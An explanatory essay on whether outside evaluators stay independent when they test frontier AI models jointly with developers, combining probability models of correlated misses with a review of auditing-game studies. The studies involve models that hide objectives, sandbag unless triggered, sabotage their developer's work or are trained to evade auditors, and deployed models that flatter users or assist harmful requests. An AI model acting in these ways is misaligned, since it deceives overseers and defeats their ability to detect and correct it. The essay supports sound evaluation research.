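# Independence and Groupthink When AI Developers and Outside Evaluators Test Models Together

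## Who tests frontier AI models, and what independence means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them test them for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They also increasingly bring in outside evaluators, people or organizations they do not employ, to test the models or review the companies' safety claims. These evaluators are meant to catch problems the developer overlooks. Working closely with the developer gives them deeper access to the system, but it may also lead them to overlook the same problems.

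From May 2025 until the release of GPT‑5 that August, a team from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacked the safeguards that OpenAI had built to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT‑5 from helping people misuse biology. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company gave the team unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with certain guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The two sides met about once a week, and UK AISI retested the safeguards as OpenAI strengthened them. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the product, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforces its policies or trains its filters. By OpenAI's account, UK AISI judged the whole system substantially stronger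 at the end.

This was a joint test, one in which developer and outside evaluator share planning, access, information or analysis.

### Red teaming, and the parties who do it

What UK AISI did is called red teaming. A red team deliberately attacks or probes a system to find its flaws before others do. The blue team defends the system; for an AI model, that means the people who build and run its safeguards and monitoring. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the colours to the US military, which in the 1960s called the people who modelled Soviet behaviour the red team and used blue for the American side. Computer security specialists adopted the terms, and AI developers borrowed them from that field. In computer security, purple teaming means that red and blue teams work side by side and share techniques and findings as they go. The weekly meetings between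 UK AISI and OpenAI come close to this.

In computer security, red teaming usually has a definite goal, such as getting into a particular network. With AI models the term is looser. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together testers from companies, universities and government in December 2024, and they acknowledged that no best practices existed for red teaming a model. People often use the term interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do. In an executive order of October 2023, since revoked, President Biden defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and "in collaboration with developers of AI". The official American definition therefore already included working with the developer, but Feffer and colleagues point out that it left open who else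 should take part, what resources they should have, and how to report the results.

They also cite Wood and Duggan's older warning from the security field that red teaming "is not an audit". People who treat it as one risk hearing less about possible weaknesses. This is a real argument for friendly relations between the teams, and it weighs against most of what follows.

CSET notes that a red team can prove that a flaw exists but not that a system has none. If a report contains no serious findings, the system may be sound or the team may have looked in the wrong places, and the reader can't easily tell which. The developer also influences where the team looks, because a company that organises an exercise picks the testers and scenarios based on its own predictions of what could go wrong.

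In first-party testing, the developer's own staff test the model. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, describing this at a workshop as a practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". In second-party testing, an outsider does the work under contract to the developer. In third-party testing, in the strict sense, the tester has no such contract and may be a public institute, an academic group or an unaffiliated individual.

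Developers use the words differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls all of the company's outside assessors third parties, though OpenAI offers all of them compensation, either money or free use of its models. Some decline it, and none of it depends on the results. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published refer to the assessor as "Supplier". Under the strict usage, many of these assessments are second-party. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of developers, lists among the purposes of third-party assessment confirming a developer's evaluations or claims, adding methodological independence and supplementing expertise. Confirming a claim is a different job from looking for whatever might be wrong, and an evaluator hired to confirm a claim may never look for other problems.

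### From arm's length to a desk inside

Arrangements differ in who chooses the questions, who sees what, and who may publish.

In an arm's-length test, the outside evaluator plans and runs everything without the developer's guidance, usually with less access. The simplest case is a researcher who finds a flaw in a product already on the market. She chooses the question, has the same access as any customer, and can publish when she likes, unless she reports through a channel with its own terms. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve such channels run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Nine allow public disclosure, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Google's programme accepts reports on three of the four categories of prompt attack it distinguishes, so a developer can influence which questions get answered even in arm's-length testing.

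A commissioned evaluation is a step closer to the developer. An outside team uses its own methods to study an open-ended question, but it tests an early version of the model that the developer supplies. For GPT‑5, OpenAI gave such teams selected internal results and let several of them read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The teams may publish after OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text for confidentiality and accuracy. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, published a report on GPT‑5 under these terms.

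Briefed experts have a narrower role. To find out how much ChatGPT Agent and GPT‑5 could help a novice with dangerous biology, OpenAI invited experts to try scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request. They scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The experts chose the scenarios, but OpenAI set the question, collected the answers through a structured survey and reported the results in its system cards, the documents describing a model's tests and risks at release.

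Sometimes outsiders review the developer's methods instead of running tests themselves. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and alter, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious actor could make them. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that, so over several weeks OpenAI showed assessors its procedure and samples of the results, and they recommended changes. The company published which recommendations it adopted and why it declined the rest. Reviewers in this position can object to an experiment, but they see only the evidence the developer chose to produce.

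In shared sessions, both teams work on the system together and share their questions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such work with UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic gave the government testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities, and direct access to the scores its filters assigned to each attempt. In critical phases, the teams were in daily contact. Anthropic explained that testers could then "target high-value testing areas rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work on 12 September 2025, and UK AISI's announcement that day referred readers to the companies' posts for the lessons learned.

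Finally, embedded evaluators work inside the developer's organisation, with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them observing models during training, following decisions about the models and talking directly to employees. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. METR has since moved six people into Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they may publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can demand redactions, the removal of passages from an evaluator's report. Greater access does not necessarily mean less freedom to publish, since evaluators with much narrower access to Anthropic still need permission.

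### Two kinds of independence

Most disputes over these terms concern organisational independence, meaning freedom from the developer's influence through money, ownership, career prospects, access or control of publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also wants them to have expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish, according to the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Clubic). Critics reply that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators.

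*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and to communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to sustain this work over years. The paper distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access it requires. In a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes, for instance, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Nothing in the published record indicates that Kenya ran any model itself.

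Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that those with authority over design but not over infrastructure were never more than partially independent. This partly follows from their definitions, since their measure of independence includes secure access to infrastructure. But they also argue plausibly, following earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, that an evaluator who needs the same access next year has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, even if nobody asks for a change.

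Independence of judgement differs from organisational independence. A team has it when it reaches its findings before the other team's views can influence it, so that the two do not share errors. Suppose a model has a flaw in how it handles uploaded files, and the developer has never thought to look there. A state-funded institute that takes no money from the developer and may publish whatever it likes comes to test the model. On the first morning, the developer's staff present a good list of known weaknesses, and the institute spends its three weeks working through it. The list does not include file uploads, so the institute misses the flaw despite its organisational independence. Now suppose a contractor whom the developer pays, and who needs the developer's consent to publish, gets the model with no briefing. She tries file uploads in the second week because nobody has told her what matters.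 Her judgement is independent and she finds the flaw, but the developer decides whether the public hears of it.

The briefing in that example is similar to the one Anthropic gave its government testers. Briefing testers makes sense because a team that rediscovers known problems wastes scarce time. Whether the time saved outweighs the areas left untested as a result is an empirical question. The companies' accounts of successful joint tests can't answer it, because they would not include a flaw that both teams missed.

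Engineers who check safety-critical software define independence in more detail. IEEE 1012, a professional standard for verifying and validating systems, divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence, and NASA uses the same division for its mission software. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They should also use their own tools; if they have to share a tool with the developers, they must first test it for errors that could hide errors in the product. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when, and can report without the developers' prior approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the budget for the checking.

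Technical independence corresponds roughly to independence of judgement, and managerial and financial independence to the organisational kind. OpenAI's commissioned evaluations fall short on managerial independence, because the assessors need written approval before they publish. The work with UK AISI raises more of a question about technical independence. IEEE 1012 describes an "integrated" form of checking in which the checkers work alongside the developers to give quick feedback, while their funding and management stay separate from the developers', and it treats some loss of technical independence as the trade-off.

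### Groupthink, conflict of interest and complacency

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, introduced his theory of groupthink in the early 1970s to explain how able advisers had talked one another into disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. He defined it as a way of thinking that people fall into when they are deeply involved in a cohesive in-group and their "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action". A group that weighs the alternatives before agreeing doesn't meet this definition, even if its conclusion is wrong. Janis worked from case histories, and later experiments have supported only parts of his theory.

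People often use "groupthink" for any mistake that several people make together, which hides differences that matter in a joint test. For example, a tester may suspect that a developer's monitor fails when a user switches language halfway through a conversation. In the weekly meetings everyone, including her own colleagues, has come to call the monitor the strong part of the system. If she drops her doubt because she doesn't want to hold the group up, the problem is groupthink. If she runs the test and finds the failure, but reports it as minor because her employer hopes the developer will renew its contract, the problem is a conflict of interest, since her thinking about the monitor was clear. If she never runs the test because she assumes the developer's staff already have, the problem is complacency, which is a fall in effort or suspicion because people assume that a system, partner or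 process is sound. Complacency can occur without a close group or a financial interest.

The three cases look much alike from outside, since in each a warning is missing from a report or weaker than it should be, but they need different remedies. If the problem is groupthink, it may help to have each tester write down her view before the meeting, or to assign someone to argue against the consensus. Neither would do much for the tester with a contract to protect, because she already knows what she found. Her case calls for changes in who pays, who picks the evaluator and who controls the report. A team whose funding creates no conflict of interest can still be complacent. One way to check for complacency is to plant known defects, called seeded flaws, before testing and measure how many the testers find.

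Even without these causes, two teams can miss the same flaw because they trained on the same published attacks or use the same tools. A team's miss rate is the probability that it fails to find a given flaw. Two teams' misses are correlated when they miss the same flaws more often than expected by chance. Even a skilled second team may then add little, because the first team has already found most of the flaws it finds.

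## How shared work changes the chance of missing a flaw

Access to the developer's staff and systems should help an outside evaluator miss fewer flaws, but shared briefings and tools will probably make its misses more correlated with the developer's. We can use probability theory to calculate how much extra correlation a given gain in access can offset, but not to find the actual miss rates or correlation in any real test.

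### The joint miss rate

Suppose we pick one flaw at random from all those in a model. X₁ is 1 if the developer misses it and 0 if the developer finds it, and X₂ is defined the same way for the outside evaluator. The average of X₁ is the developer's miss rate, p₁, and the average of X₂ is the outside evaluator's, p₂. The product X₁·X₂ equals 1 only when both teams miss the flaw, so its average is the joint miss rate.

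The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Therefore:

P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

When ρ is zero, only the first term remains, so two teams that each miss half the flaws together miss a quarter of them. A positive ρ raises this joint miss rate, and a negative ρ, which means each team tends to find what the other misses, lowers it.

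Suppose a developer misses 30% of flaws and can choose between two outside evaluators. One works at arm's length with limited access and misses 60%, but its misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the developer's. The other is embedded with the developer and misses 35%. The table gives the results for a model with 100 flaws. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Outsider | Outsider's miss rate | ρ | Flaws both miss | Flaws only the outsider finds |
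|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's length | 60% | 0.1 | 20 | 10 |
| Embedded | 35% | 0.2 | 15 | 15 |
| Embedded | 35% | 0.45 | 20 | 10 |
| Embedded | 35% | 0.7 | 26 | 4 |

The embedded outsider is the better choice only while ρ is below about 0.45. At that value, the embedded outsider finds 65 flaws and the arm's-length outsider finds 40, but each finds about ten that the developer missed. The useful figure is therefore how many of the developer's misses an outsider catches, which cannot be calculated from the outsider's overall success rate alone.

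The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If embedding lowers the outsider's miss rate only to 50%, the embedded outsider loses its advantage once ρ rises above about 0.23. If the developer misses 10% of flaws instead of 30%, and the two outsiders stay as in the table, the break-even point falls from 0.45 to about 0.28, because a developer who misses few flaws gains less from a capable outsider who thinks the same way.

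Access could lower the miss rate a lot, but how much it does so is an open question. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a fixed list of prompts with a campaign that adapts to the model. In Kaur's example, the campaign draws harmful output from an unsafe model nine times in ten and from an acceptably safe one once in ten. A single campaign that draws no harmful output is then about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts, if each prompt has a one in a thousand chance of drawing harm from an unsafe model and half that chance with a safer one. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the arithmetic and did not measure them. Knowing how a safeguard works might plausibly help evaluators build a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones this sharply.

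The calculation also holds the developer's miss rate, p₁, fixed, but p₁ rises if the developer's staff test less carefully because outsiders are present. With an embedded outsider at ρ = 0.2, an increase in p₁ from 30% to 40% raises the joint miss rate from 15% to about 19%.

### Why separate teams still share misses

Two teams that never speak usually still have a nonzero correlation in the flaws they miss. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) introduced the model that explains why. It dealt with programs that separate teams write to the same specification, so that one program can compensate for another's errors. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extended the idea to teams looking for faults in a single program, which is closer to a joint test.

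In their version, a flaw's difficulty is the probability that a team using a given method will miss it. Suppose half the flaws in a model are easy, with a difficulty of 0.1, and half are hard, with a difficulty of 0.7. Each team then misses 40% of flaws on average. If two teams' misses were independent, both would miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the flaws. But on average both miss 1% of the easy flaws and 49% of the hard ones, which is 25% of all flaws.

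The two teams haven't influenced each other at all. When one of them misses a flaw, though, the flaw is probably a hard one, so the other team is more likely to miss it as well. In general, for two teams using the same method:

P(both miss) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find, and Littlewood and colleagues are certain that this is not true of any real method. In the example, the variance is 0.09, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.375.

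A correlation of 0.375 is well above the 0.1 assumed earlier for the arm's-length outsider. If the arm's-length outsider's correlation with the developer were also 0.375, the two would both miss 26% of flaws, and the embedded outsider would remain the better choice until its own correlation reached about 0.73. An embedded outsider faces the same hard flaws, so its correlation starts from a similar minimum, and the case against embedding depends on how much shared work adds to it.

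In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested whether programs written by coding agents, AI systems that write software, fail independently. They had agents write a missile-launch decision program from one specification, varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. They then ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson found the same pattern with student programmers in 1986. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The agents also had overlapping training data, so the specification may not account for all of the excess.

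Even so, combining programs reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while three programs voting by majority failed on 131. A second opinion can therefore be useful even when it is far from independent. Writing programs differs from testing models, but a joint test also has a specification, the policy that defines what counts as a harmful answer. If that policy omits a harm, two teams that both use it to score answers may miss that harm, even if they work separately.

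The model under test can also make a flaw hard for every team to find. Kaur considers a model that infers it is being tested and so adopts a single strategy of good behaviour. Every team then sees behaviour produced by that same strategy, which limits how much they can collectively learn, no matter how many teams take part.

Littlewood and colleagues assume that, for any particular flaw, one team's result has no effect on the other's. Shared work breaks that assumption and adds a second source of correlation, because how the outside evaluator handles a flaw may depend on how the developer handled it. Independent judgement removes only this second source.

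Giving testers a record of known vulnerabilities, as Anthropic did, can lower or raise the correlation. It falls when testers skip the listed problems and so have more time for flaws the developer missed, but rises when they use the record as a guide to where the flaws are. How testers are supposed to use a briefing therefore matters a good deal, and a ban on briefings would prevent the helpful use along with the harmful one.

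### Different methods

Bev Littlewood and D. R. Miller extended the Eckhardt–Lee model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by letting teams use different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so a flaw that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Applied to finding flaws, the joint miss rate becomes:

P(both miss) = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance of the two difficulties

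If the second team instead tests for the same flaws using a method with the opposite pattern, it misses the first team's easy flaws with probability 0.7 and its hard ones with probability 0.1. Each team still misses 40% of the flaws on its own, but both miss any given flaw with probability 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. Two teams using the same method would both miss 25%, and independent misses would give 16%. Teams with suitably different methods can therefore do better than independence, while teams using the same method cannot, even if they are kept apart.

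Real methods are rarely such perfect opposites. Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to data from an earlier laboratory study of railway signalling software. Computer science students looked for faults in two simulated programs, each containing eight faults taken from real signalling work. Twenty-seven students read the code, and 36 tested how the program behaved. The two groups differed sharply on some faults. In one case, 94% of the testers missed a fault that only 15% of the code readers missed, and in another, 81% of the readers missed a fault that only 28% of the testers missed.

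On average a checker missed 42.6% of the faults and a tester 48.3%. From the results for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what pairs would miss:

- Two checkers would leave 24.4% of the faults undetected.
- Two testers would leave 30.6%.
- One checker and one tester would leave 18.9%, slightly better than the 20.6% expected under independence.

The mixed pair beats two checkers even though the testers did worse individually. The researchers calculated this from individual scores and did not run the pairs. The participants were students working on sixteen chosen faults. The researchers had moved to the laboratory partly because people at the contractors' sites they visited first did not apply the two methods independently.

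Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two rounds of method A would leave as much unreliability in a program as two rounds of method B, then one round of each leaves less, unless exactly the same flaws are hard to find with both methods. Equal effectiveness matters because a weak method may not be worth using even if it is different. The mix of flaws also matters. In the railway data, testers were much better at finding errors in the labels for train routes, which made up a quarter of the faults. When the team recalculated for a program in which these errors made up half the faults, two testers left 19.2% and the mixed pair left 19.4%. That reversal may not be real, because the calculation treats all faults of one kind as equally hard to find, which makes the repeated method look better than it is.

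For joint tests, this is a stronger reason to use different methods than to keep the teams separate. It can even be a reason to embed outside evaluators with the developer. An evaluator who uses inside access to examine training records or the monitoring system, while the developer's red team attacks the finished model, may miss very different flaws from those the red team misses. The evaluator loses most of that advantage by using the access to rerun the developer's attacks with the developer's tools.

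Someone also has to make sure that the methods differ. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a software setting in which a higher design authority requires the teams to use different methods. A voluntary joint test usually has no such authority, so the developer and the outside evaluator would have to agree on who will use which methods. They can do that at the start without exchanging findings.

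### Estimating the flaws nobody found

All of this depends on miss rates that the teams don't know, because neither has a list of the flaws it missed. Capture–recapture estimation can estimate the number of undiscovered flaws from the overlap between two teams' findings. Ecologists use it to count animals. For example, they mark and release some fish, then count the marked fish in a second catch. A high share of marked fish suggests a small population.

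In a joint test, the first team's findings play the part of the marked fish. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is:

N = n₁·n₂ / m

Suppose the developer finds 20 flaws and the outsider finds 15, with 5 in common. The developer found a third of the flaws the outsider found, so it has presumably found about a third of all flaws, and the total is about 60. Together the teams have found 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain.

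Now suppose the teams share notes as they go, and the overlap rises to 10. The estimated total falls to 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so the estimated number still undiscovered falls to 5. If the model really has 60 flaws, 35 remain undiscovered, which is five more than without sharing, even though the estimate is lower.

The estimate of remaining flaws can be wrong even when teams share nothing. Suppose there are 100 flaws with the mixed difficulties used earlier, and two teams use the same method without communicating. Each finds about 60, with 45 in common. The formula gives a total of 80, and since the teams have found 75, it implies that 5 remain when the true number is 25. If the teams use opposite methods, the formula overestimates instead. Each team still finds 60, but with only 27 in common, the formula implies that about 40 flaws remain when only 7 do.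 Teams with different methods are therefore more likely to overestimate the remaining flaws than to underestimate them, which is probably the safer mistake before a release.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested the technique on human inspectors in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They used eight versions of requirements documents with known defects, which six to eight professionals at NASA had each inspected alone. They calculated estimates for every possible smaller group of inspectors and compared them with the true counts. The estimates tended to be too low. With three inspectors, one of the better versions of the technique underestimated the count by a median of 27%, and no version was accurate enough to recommend with fewer than four. For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows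 some defects to be harder to find than others. A joint test could reach four by counting each tester as a separate inspector, provided that each one searched and logged findings alone.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam likewise report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the technique underestimates the number of remaining flaws, because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues still saw a need for experience of using it in practice. A related method replaces the first team's findings with seeded flaws.

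### Where AI flaws break the model

The simple formula assumes that the set of flaws stays the same, that every flaw is equally easy to find, that the teams work independently, and that people can tell when two findings are the same flaw. Software inspections meet the first assumption because everyone reads the same document, but joint tests of AI models often don't. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards while UK AISI was testing them, so the second round faced a different set of flaws from the first. A repaired flaw can't turn up again, which reduces the overlap and inflates the estimate. To avoid this, both teams would have to finish searching the same version before anyone repaired it.

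An AI model also has no fixed list of flaws. If one tester gets dangerous instructions by writing in Welsh and another gets them by writing in Zulu, they may have found two flaws or a single weakness in handling less common languages. Even for ordinary documents, Briand and colleagues needed two people to merge duplicate reports. The organisers of a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference faced a harder version of this problem. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that separating systematic flaws from single instances of failure was crucial in deciding what to count. In the example above, a strict rule for matching reports might give 5 flaws in common and a loose rule 10, which would change the estimate of remaining flaws from 30 to 5 on the same evidence. The teams should at least set the rule before they see each other's findings.

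Flaws also differ in severity, which complicates counting them. A model may refuse outright, give a vague hint or supply complete instructions, so the number of flaws depends on which responses the scorer counts as failures. Even when teams agree on that threshold, a count gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a catastrophic one. Littlewood and colleagues handle this in ordinary software by weighting each fault by how often it makes the program fail. That works less well for AI misuse, where a rare failure may do the most damage. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the distribution of severity as well as the number of flaws its automated method found. A joint test could make a separate estimate for each level of severity, but the most severe level may contain too few findings to support one.

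Finally, a model's output is partly random, so a tester can use a prompt that sometimes exposes a flaw and still see nothing wrong. Suppose a type of prompt produces a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. A team that runs 520 such prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, has a 59% chance of seeing no harmful answers. By Kaur's calculation, a clean result of that size barely distinguishes this model from one that fails half as often. If a second team runs the same 520 prompts afresh, the chance that both teams see no harmful answers drops to about 35%. These misses come from random sampling, so they are independent even when the teams share every prompt. When failures are rare, it is therefore reasonable for outside evaluators to spend time repeating the developer's tests.

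## Experiments with separate teams testing AI models

To measure a team's miss rate, someone has to know which flaws the team should have found. In an auditing game, the organisers know this because one team trains a model to have a particular flaw. Another team looks for the flaw without knowing what it is, so it starts with independent judgement, and the organisers can check its answer.

### Auditing games

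Marks and colleagues introduced this design for language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then asked teams of researchers to uncover it.

Results from a few human teams can't show whether access, skill or luck made the difference. Expert auditors are hard to recruit in large numbers, and a team can't play the same game twice because it already knows the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gets around both problems by having AI agents replay the game many times from the same starting point. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and agents often fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

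This may be evidence for keeping searches separate, but the extra attempts alone could explain the result. If each attempt has a 13% chance of success, four independent attempts have a 43% chance of at least one success. A test of whether separation mattered would compare the pooled agents with an equal number that shared notes from the start. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so the success rates may be inflated.

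Anthropic found that two kinds of access were key to these agents winning: interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a search of its training data. Outside evaluators who can only chat with a model have neither. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), an AI auditor also uncovered a model's secret more often when it had output from interpretability tools than when it saw only a prompt and response.

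*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, led by UK AISI, in which human auditors had to work out which models were sandbagging, or hiding how capable they were. Three or four people built five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger, and the other three were benign. The builders gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. The auditors, another three or four people, were not allowed to learn how the builders had made the models and had to disclose any leak.

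After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They estimated a greater than 90% chance that each of the three benign models was sandbagging. They were confident about deploying only one model, Cedar, which was sandbagging by imitating a weaker model.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and the auditors raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also stopped suspecting one of the benign models. But they lowered their estimate for the other sandbagger, Oak, from 93% to 49%, so they finished with two right out of five. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking tasks, and the auditors ran out of time before they could train any model on those. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis suggests that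 training Oak on them would probably have exposed it.

These auditors had about as much independence of judgement as an outside evaluator could want, but they still did badly. Better access improved their results, but only where they had time to use it.

The rules of the game allowed the builders to train their models to defeat the transcript reading and prompting they expected the auditors to use, but not to train against tools that examine a model's internals. Those tools did point to a sandbagging model, but they also gave false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them. A developer who knows all of an outside evaluator's methods could end up tailoring a model to those methods without intending to hide anything, so the evaluator has a reason to keep some of them private until the test is over.

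After the game, the two teams worked together to try several more methods. By then everyone knew the answers, so the results don't show how well the teams would have done had they worked together from the start. Taylor and colleagues treat success at that stage as weak evidence that the auditors could have won.

An in-house auditing game at Anthropic went better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An Anthropic researcher had two hours to sort them, using about 2,100 test conversations from an automated agent, and classified all five correctly. The task was much easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. The researcher didn't know which versions were saboteurs, but he shared an employer and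 tools with the people who built them, and he plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits.

Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. An outside reviewer who received only the agent's summary would probably have missed two saboteurs, so access to raw transcripts can matter a great deal even when a developer shares its conclusions openly.

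The game also supports giving outside testers inside access. The saboteurs misbehaved mainly on tasks related to Anthropic's own work, and Treutlein and colleagues expected them to be hard to tell apart from benign models without data resembling those tasks. But the saboteurs also misbehaved on some unrelated coding tasks, which made them easier to catch. A saboteur that misbehaved only on internal work might get past an outside tester who had never seen that work.

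### Does a briefing steer the tester?

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested tools on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts.

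Tools that examine a model's internals helped less than the earlier games might suggest. They raised the success rate from about 40% to 47% on one group of models that were relatively easy to audit, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. The agent sometimes underused a tool or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Evaluators with deep access may have the same trouble if nobody on their team has practised using it.

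One of these comparisons comes close to testing the effect of a briefing. The agent kept its ordinary chat access but could also read summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, another automated testing tool, had held with the model and scored as the most concerning or bizarre. The agent's overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but its success on some individual behaviours changed greatly. With the summaries, it found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a behaviour involving animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60.

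The agent could still do everything it had done before, so the summaries must have changed how it searched. It may have followed them towards the subjects they covered, or spent too much of its limited output discussing them. Petri had used a standard set of scenarios that wasn't designed to cover every kind of flaw, and many were about opportunities for serious sabotage. A developer's list of known vulnerabilities has similar gaps. I expect human testers to be better than this agent at setting a briefing aside, but the result is a reason to check.

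Neither these games nor the 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI compared joint and separate testing of the same AI model, which is the main gap in the evidence. A direct experiment would give some teams the developer's briefing and regular meetings, and have others work alone with the same access and time. The organisers would count how many seeded flaws each group found, especially flaws missing from the briefing. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so part of the material already exists.

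### The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models through the ordinary developer API. Each company relaxed some of its external filters to allow the tests. They published their findings on 27 August.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's side of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested OpenAI's GPT‑4o, GPT‑4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. They judged none of the models to be "egregiously misaligned", but GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1 were often willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (excessive agreement with the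 user). In the worst cases, models encouraged people who seemed to be delusional. The report is inconsistent about o4-mini, ranking it at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models in the opening summary but later including it among the OpenAI models that did worse on many measures.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On questions meant to test whether models make up facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

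In the exercise, separate teams tested the same models with different tools, but their incentives were not independent. The companies sell competing products, and each knew that the other was writing about its models at the same time. Rivalry could have made the reports harsher, or the prospect of a reply could have made them gentler. The companies also exchanged results before publication to help avoid major misunderstandings. Without a third tester free of these pressures, there is no way to tell how much they affected the findings.

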